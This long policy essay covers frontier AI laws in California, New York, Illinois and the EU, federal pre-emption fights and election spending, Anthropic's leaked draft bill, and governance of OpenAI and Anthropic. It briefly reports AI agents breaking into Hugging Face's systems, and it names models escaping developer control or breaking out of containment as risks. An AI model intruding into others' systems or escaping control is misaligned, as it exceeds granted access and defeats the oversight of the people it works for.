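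SB 53's narrower definition could affect whether companies must report real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets the test for deception or causes damage on a catastrophic scale. A company could therefore argue that it didn't have to report a break-in to California, even one that was covered worldwide and that most people would call serious.

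### Laws outside California and the new auditors

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53, and she signed it that December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. It gives New York officials no general power to stop a release.

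Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Audits would address a weakness of SB 53, under which the state mostly has to rely on a company's own account of what it has done. They would also have been useful to OpenAI's old board, which disagreed with its chief executive about whether he had followed internal safety rules.

Audit requirements are of little use without competent, independent auditors. In September 2026 California adopted laws on AI auditors. An earlier version of one of them, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (July 2025), required the state to enroll auditors and publish information about them, and included rules against misconduct and conflicts of interest. It did not require companies to hire an auditor, but the committee presented it as preparation in case a later law did. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, supported that version,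 and industry associations opposed it. A register of auditors is a modest step, but it addresses part of Helen Toner's concern about auditors who depend on the companies they examine.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

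The EU therefore has a version of the power that SB 1047 would have given California's courts. But a withdrawal from Europe would not stop a company from training a model or selling it elsewhere, and the Commission would have to be willing to deny European businesses a product that their competitors could use.

### Evidence on compliance

There is little official evidence about compliance because the laws are new. New York's law has not taken effect, Illinois' audits are more than a year away, and the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models were not due to begin until August 2026. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but California does not have to publish its first yearly summaries of incidents and employee reports until 2027.

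Those summaries will leave out names. They may show how many incidents companies reported, but outsiders will not be able to check whether a particular company reported an incident already in the news.

OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents with their 2026 models, but OpenAI had published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, long before any state required it. Continued publication is good evidence that companies can meet SB 53's requirements without much difficulty, but much weaker evidence that the law changed what they do. Outsiders would learn more from a penalty against a company that broke its own framework, because it would show that the state had noticed the violation and acted on it.

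### Disclosure and restraint

The main criticism of these laws is that a company can describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway. SB 53 forbids this only if the company's own framework does. The criticism is especially strong after the board fight, because OpenAI's directors had some information and the legal authority to act on it, and still lost. A government office that receives a report but has no authority to stop a model is in some ways weaker than those directors were.

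Supporters of disclosure can reply that the information in a report gives power to people besides its recipient. California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so a company that has published an assessment of a danger will find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Employees can compare what their company publishes with what they see at work, and legislators can use incident reports to decide whether stricter rules are needed. OpenAI's directors had no such help from courts, employees or legislators, partly because they had kept their evidence secret.

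The reply is more convincing for dangers that develop slowly. A lawsuit can compensate people after an accident, and a legislature can act after several warnings, but neither would help much if the first serious failure were a catastrophe. The reply also depends on how much the public learns. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed description of a weakness could help an attacker, but it also leaves outsiders with less information to act on.

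There is also a political argument for disclosure, since SB 1047's stronger powers never took effect. California and New York each considered a ban on releasing dangerous models, and each passed a law without one. If supporters had held out for the ban, they might have got no law at all. By accepting SB 53, they got rules that a later legislature can strengthen, as Illinois did by adding audits. It is uncertain whether legislators will also add the power to stop a release, because the companies that objected to it in 2024 have since become much richer.

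## Federal pre-emption and election spending

Congress could override most of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single statute, because federal law takes priority over state law. Technology companies and their investors have pressed for such a statute, arguing that different rules in every state are expensive to follow. Supporters of the state laws have had to defend them in Congress, in court and in elections, which has cost far more than their earlier advocacy did.

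### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, according to two sources in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The margin made state laws look safer than they were, because the moratorium would have replaced them with nothing, while later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange.

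Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws could lose some funding from a $42.5 billion broadband program.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the government also has limited power to change the terms of grants that Congress created (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026). Most states seem to agree. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, 2026). Illinois passed its audit law with the public support of Anthropic and OpenAI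 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

Federal pressure worked better when applied to one state at a time. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports, which it called "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

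Colorado retreated further, replacing its law against algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, its first move against a state law under the order. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that no court had ruled by then. The lawsuit was not the only reason for the change, since legislators had already tried for two years to amend the law.

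### The bills of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built, while letting them regulate how people use those systems. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation in total. Even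 so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part about frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what the state laws require. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. The federal government would gain the power to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

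After the November elections, Trahan proposed a major change called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. She also wanted wider incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

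A federal floor would give companies less than they want, because they could still face different rules in different states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, telling a panel in December that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". Courts would also have to decide what counts as stricter. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports but cover fewer kinds of incident.

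Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

### Anthropic's draft bill

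On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers its own draft of a federal law. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft surprised people in AI safety because Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53. In June it had also said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, that Congress should not override state law without a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today".

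Under the draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each frontier developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control as the three sources of risk that count.

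The department could not stop the model on its own. According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The government would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain how and when the harm could happen, and prove that no milder measure would prevent it. The judge would give no special weight to the department's opinion. An order could halt a model's training, release or use inside the company, but it would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

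CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model under the draft bill. Anthropic says export controls and other national security powers would remain.

The draft would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and test results, undergo independent evaluations and report incidents. These requirements make up most of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft also lists states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by "statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action". In the leaked text, this clause was not connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept that power. Wiblin thinks the clause has no purpose unless the drafters meant to take the power away.

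The three states' safety laws don't let officials halt a model, but state courts can issue orders under general law. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A completed version of the clause could block such requests.

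### Wiblin's criticism and Anthropic's defense

Wiblin mainly objects that one official could prevent any action. If the Commerce Secretary declined to go to court, nobody else could use the new procedure, even if California's government were alarmed. He also doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as an imminent risk.

Wiblin understands why Anthropic distrusts federal officials. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls on its models. But he thinks this is a reason to leave more power with the states. As a simple fix, he suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court.

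Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and did not think it covered everything Congress should pass. He said the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power. The draft would leave state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability in place. It would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and require reports when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems. Cimino argued that some members of Congress will not vote for safety rules unless the bill also limits regulation.

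He defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion by pointing out that they come from California law. They do appear in SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when a government may intervene, and would also require the danger to be imminent. Thresholds that are reasonable for planning and disclosure may be much too high for an emergency order.

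In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi collected reactions from other readers, who disagreed about how bad the draft was. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it would leave people less protected than existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its powers over emergency shutdowns and new safety regulations. He noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers. He also criticized the lack of licensing for auditors, who might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

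Anthropic promised to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but blamed its communication. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic had not offered to let states halt a model themselves.

### The committees and their donors

The board fight had some influence on later politics through OpenAI. Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, advised Altman during his dismissal, joined the company in early 2024 and was running its global policy by August. He had earlier helped set up Fairshake, a political committee that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics of cryptocurrency. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes the company as much more combative under Lehane than it was in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for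 licensing. OpenAI says it had decided to oppose SB 1047 before Lehane took over global policy.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, copied Fairshake's approach. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. Members of a rival group wrote in Common Dreams that Lehane had been involved in setting up Leading the Future. OpenAI says the donations of its president, Greg Brockman, are personal.

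The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave Leading the Future $50 million in total, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million and reportedly withdrew a pledge of $25 million more. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) points out that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, although its main committee had reported only $50.3 million to the FEC. By summer 2026, the network's opponents put the total at $140 million.

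The network wants one national standard in place of state rules. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about the issue and does not have to name its donors. By October the network was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that many of the network's advertisements discuss immigration or the economy and never mention AI. Victories won with such advertisements are weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules.

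Public First Action, formed to oppose Leading the Future, had raised $80 million by autumn 2026. Half came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. This made Anthropic the largest known donor to a group that opposes federal pre-emption, while Anthropic was circulating a bill that would override state laws. The company defends this by saying it objects only to pre-emption without a strong federal standard. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June 2026, also supports regulation.

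These sums are much larger than what safety groups previously spent on politics. Anthropic's first donation to Public First Action alone equaled a rough estimate of annual spending on all direct AI safety advocacy, $20 million. A charity with a few good lobbyists could take part in the debate over SB 1047, but it cannot match an opponent's election spending without very rich donors.

### Alex Bores and the November elections

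Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation, was Leading the Future's first major target. Think Big spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and he lost his Democratic primary in June 2026, which he blamed on AI "oligarchs". The spending probably hurt him, but a candidate can lose a primary for many reasons. His defeat still gave other legislators reason to fear that regulating AI might reduce their own chances of election. If some then stayed quiet about AI, election results would not show that effect.

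Groups on the other side also spent money to help their candidates. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee win her primary in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

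On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Committees tied to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates whom American Mission had backed with more than $500,000 each also lost.

Most of the network's other candidates won, but mainly because it had chosen safe seats, so these wins don't show that its spending changed any results. According to an Intercept analysis of FEC records, reported by HR NEWS, the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

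In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This figure may overstate support for safety rules, because the question combined two subjects and many people dislike data centers for fear of higher electricity bills. Polls before the election also found that voters did not rank AI among their main concerns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described a national swing that carried Democrats to victory even in places they had not expected to win, so some of Leading the Future's candidates would have lost whatever they thought about AI.

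The results show that large donations could not protect the industry's allies from such a swing. They also changed the bargaining over pre-emption, because from January supporters of a bill to override state laws will need Democratic votes in both houses. Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to overcome a veto by Trump, so a strict federal safety law would need his consent or many Republican votes. If neither side compromises, the state laws will stay in force.

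### How far the comparison with the board fight holds

Like OpenAI's old board, states have legal authority over AI companies and face well-funded opponents. Utah and Colorado both backed down without a court ruling against them, much as the board backed down without anyone showing that its dismissal of Sam Altman was unlawful.

Companies can also threaten to leave a state, just as OpenAI's employees threatened to leave the company. Lapowsky notes reports that OpenAI suspended plans to expand its San Francisco offices while urging Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. OpenAI declined to comment. Such a threat is weaker against California, which can survive losing some offices, than the employees' threat was against OpenAI, which could hardly have survived losing nearly all its staff.

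State regulation is also harder to reverse than a board decision because several states have passed laws. Nobody else could keep Altman out once OpenAI's board gave in, but when Colorado weakened its law, the laws in California and New York remained, and Illinois added another law two months later. Opponents who want to change policy state by state have to win repeatedly. Seventeen months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, they had not overturned any of the three main frontier AI laws.

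The surviving state laws have not shown that a state can impose a rule that the whole industry is determined to defeat. The bans on dangerous releases in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act never became law, and two leading AI companies endorsed the Illinois law.

Unlike OpenAI's old board, supporters of regulation have a wealthy ally. But half of Public First Action's money comes from Anthropic, a frontier developer that the laws regulate, and Anthropic's draft bill showed that its interests can differ from those of other safety advocates. If Anthropic accepted a weaker federal law, the campaign against pre-emption could lose its largest known donor just before Congress voted.

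## Company governance after 2023: OpenAI's restructuring, Anthropic's trust and outside evaluators

While campaigning for state AI laws, Encode also fought to keep a charity in control of OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control, and Encode submitted a brief against the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California enforced the charter that OpenAI's directors had been unable to defend in November 2023, when OpenAI accepted terms that left the charity in control.

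### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

In a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, the UCLA nonprofit law expert explained what the charity stood to lose. On paper, the charity could dismiss the chief executive, direct the company's work and collect all profits above a cap on investors' returns, which for Microsoft was 100 times its investment. Under the plan, the charity would give all this up for a minority stake with weaker voting rights, and would probably become an ordinary grantmaking foundation.

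OpenAI had a serious reason to restructure. It had hoped for $1 billion in donations but had raised only $130 million by 2019, so it turned to investors, who dislike a board that can stop a profitable product for humanity's sake. Chan Loui could see how the charity's directors might defend the plan by arguing that their purpose was to develop artificial general intelligence safely and that they could not do so without the money.

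A year after the board fight, Wiblin argued that control of OpenAI might be worth more to the charity than any payment, at a time when people were discussing a stake of about $37.5 billion. Foundations find it hard to spend more than a few billion dollars well in this field, and even that takes years, whereas a board that controls OpenAI can be present when the company makes its main decisions. His argument was nearly the opposite of the lesson that safety funders supposedly drew from the board fight.

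Chan Loui agreed that money could not replace control, but she doubted that the charity still had much control to sell. It had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the business at $157 billion. The charity's original employees had moved to the company years earlier, so when the board dismissed Sam Altman, almost everyone who worked at OpenAI had an interest in the business. Hardly anyone except a few part-time directors could speak for the charity.

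In April 2025 an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* asked the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring. OpenAI partly retreated in May. It still planned to create a public benefit corporation, but the charity would control it.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after learning of the plan. That was before either the letter or Encode's brief, so the campaigners did not start the investigation. Her office credits the retreat to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. The campaigners may still have given the officials better arguments or made a quiet settlement harder to defend.

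### Why charity law worked

Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, whereas a charity has a public official responsible for protecting its purpose. In Delaware, that official is the attorney general, who represents the people the charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that hold assets or do business in California, as OpenAI does.

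Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta had an easier task than the old board. They only had to prevent a transaction, while the directors had to keep a company running under a new chief executive, which they could not do without its staff. Even if every employee had threatened to resign, the attorneys general could still have sued to stop the restructuring. Bonta made it fairly clear that a lawsuit was the alternative when he told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the revised plan.

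The officials also had their own resources. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, so she did not have to rely on OpenAI's managers to understand the deal, and nobody at OpenAI could vote her out of the negotiation.

However, California stood to lose tax revenue if OpenAI left, and Chan Loui had predicted that the state would want to keep the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) opens with several paragraphs on the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides and the more than $1 billion a year it contributes to the state's economy. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. An attorney general who wants a company to stay has some reason not to push it too hard, so the safety concessions may be smaller than a negotiator with less at stake would have obtained.

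This kind of enforcement also depends on OpenAI having begun as a charity and still having charitable assets for officials to protect. They could not act on the same grounds against a competitor that had always been an ordinary company.

### The terms of October 2025

The charity holds a special class of shares through which its board alone appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. While the charity holds those shares, the company also needs the charity's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or, with a few exceptions, issue other shares that can vote for directors.

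On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is stricter than the duty to balance interests that Delaware normally imposes on directors of a public benefit corporation. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to justify the delay as a fair compromise with investors.

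The Safety and Security Committee of the charity's board reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require changes or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the state that contract and any important amendments.

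The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. This is an improvement on 2022, when Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But if a chief executive withheld information from the directors, Kolter would not receive it either.

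Halting a release is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive. Staff would probably complain about a delayed model, but few would resign over it, and a competitor could hardly use the delay to hire the whole company. A committee that can halt releases could do something close to what Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to do in 2017. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, which suggests he thought it was worthwhile.

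The committee's power matters little unless it holds when management disagrees. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model that same month, but executives can postpone a product without any committee. The decision would be good evidence for the new arrangement only if the committee had insisted on it or had made clear that it would.

Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the charity's expense. Members of the charity's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware also gets advance notice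 of significant governance changes.

### Where the settlement is weak

The charity and the company can share most of their directors. Delaware required only two members of the charity's board, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. The others may both supervise the company and run it. California's remedy is annual training on the difference between the two duties, which seems weak protection against a conflict of interest.

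Requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety issues does not necessarily make them cautious. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who sincerely believes that the benefits are urgent, or that a less careful competitor will get there first, can vote for a risky release without thinking about money. OpenAI's executives made a similar argument in November 2023, when they told the board that destroying the company would betray the mission. Directors must also decide which questions count as safety issues, and a tight launch date may look like a commercial matter until something goes wrong.

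Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the board fight, in which the charity's directors tried to exert control, but they lost, so the example does little to refute him.

The charity's board can also give up its special shares, and the attorneys general can agree to new terms. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI could then repeat its argument that it needs investors' money to fulfill its mission, which the officials have already accepted in part.

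The settlement is still a gain for people who wanted company governance to survive. In December 2024 OpenAI was planning to end the charity's control. A year later the charity had kept control, and a court could hear a complaint if OpenAI broke the agreement. There is no known case yet of the committee stopping a product that management was determined to sell.

### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

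Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its role in governing the company after the board fight, although two of its first trustees soon left because of their policy work. The trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees would have to choose directors willing to do so.

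Anthropic's trust has a board majority only if it fills all its seats. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October 2026. Four were for the trust to fill, but one of those was vacant. The trust's three directors could therefore tie with the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break ties. Unless that rule has an exception, he could have settled a tied vote about his own job.

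On 26 October Anthropic published the documents for its first public sale of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel" structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders gets one special share, Class F. This share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four founders can outvote all the public stockholders together. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the split among ordinary voting shares.

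The shares began trading on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' share without payment. The trust's share has no expiry date. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the public stockholders would then elect the remaining directors, and the whole board would move to staggered three-year terms, which make a quick takeover harder.

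All this protects Anthropic well against outside investors. A safety advocate would also want to know whether the trust could win a dispute with Anthropic's founders and staff.

Anthropic's trust looks weaker because others may be able to overrule it. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In the company's certificate of incorporation, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes from the share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get their own class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters.

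If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the same kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's staff could then bring back a popular chief executive by voting, without threatening to destroy the company as OpenAI's staff had to. A vote would be more orderly and might stop a reckless trust from wrecking the company, but a trustee who expected to lose it would think hard before starting a dispute.

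The trust's membership has also moved away from AI safety. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None has made a career in AI safety, as Christiano had, though their distance from the industry may help them disagree with it. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance in general.

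Anthropic's finances might give its directors more freedom than OpenAI's had in 2023. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so no single investor could quickly leave it short of cash. But it had also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and it would struggle to pay for that if the board held back its best models for long.

The company's plans could force such a choice. As Mowshowitz reads the documents, Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to competitors unless AI helps build its next models. In September Amodei had written that this process, recursive self-improvement, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic also warns stockholders that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which gives directors some legal protection if they choose caution.

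Going public makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, they need only $2 million in shares, which a group of safety-minded investors could plausibly assemble. In a private company they need 2 percent, which for Anthropic would have been $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the offering. Delaware still gives directors broad protection, so a lawsuit would be more useful for gaining publicity and obtaining documents than for changing a decision.

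The table sets the two arrangements side by side.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The charity's board chooses all of them | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| What may directors weigh on safety? | Only the mission | Stockholders' interests, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Which board body handles safety? | A committee of the charity, with power to halt a release | A safety and risk committee of two company directors |
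| Who could undo the arrangement? | The charity's board, by giving up its special shares | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Who can take the company to court over its purpose? | The attorneys general, under charity law | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. It also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not other companies did. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's share-offering documents contain no similar promise to slow down alone.

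Anthropic can let in outside evaluators without losing much ground to its competitors, which is probably why it was willing to go first. If it slowed down, however, it would lose customers and perhaps its lead. Lostri and colleagues predicted in 2023 that AI companies would be unable to commit credibly to moving slowly, and Anthropic's position is consistent with that.

An embedded evaluator has no vote but may see more than a director. Directors usually meet a few times a year and read what managers prepare for them, while someone who works inside the company can ask an engineer how a test went. OpenAI's former directors had nobody neutral to check Ilya Sutskever's memo. An evaluator at OpenAI could now be especially useful to Kolter's committee, which can stop a release but needs to hear about the danger in time.

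The value of outside evaluation depends on terms that a company can set in its own favor, such as which files the evaluators may read, what they may publish and who can end their contract. Toner's worry about auditors at the mercy of the company applies fully here.

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for AI companies to have a board committee and an outside auditor. It has no legal force, though a company that neglects it may be embarrassed. The federal government was recommending better company governance almost three years after that approach had supposedly failed. Although the president backs the accord, it is weaker than OpenAI's agreement with California, because OpenAI could be taken to court in San Francisco if it breaks that agreement.

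### Pressing companies directly

Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that companies could not govern themselves under commercial pressure, so governments should regulate them. In late 2026, Wiblin similarly distrusted companies but worried that legislation would arrive too late. He wanted employees, journalists and informed critics to ensure that misconduct had immediate consequences.

The record supports his point about speed. California's frontier AI law took effect more than two years after Scott Wiener first outlined it, while Anthropic offered changes to its draft federal bill within weeks of the leak that exposed it to criticism.

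But the critics got the part of what they wanted that was easier for Anthropic to concede. When Wiblin wrote, the company still had not agreed that states should have the power to halt a model, and he considered who can stop a company the most important question. Companies often give way when a concession would hurt them less than the bad publicity, but Toner and McCauley were worried about cases in which it would hurt them far more.

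According to Wiblin, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in separate meetings that all began at 2 p.m., and had given each a different, unconvincing reason. OpenAI later alleged a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. The Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation.

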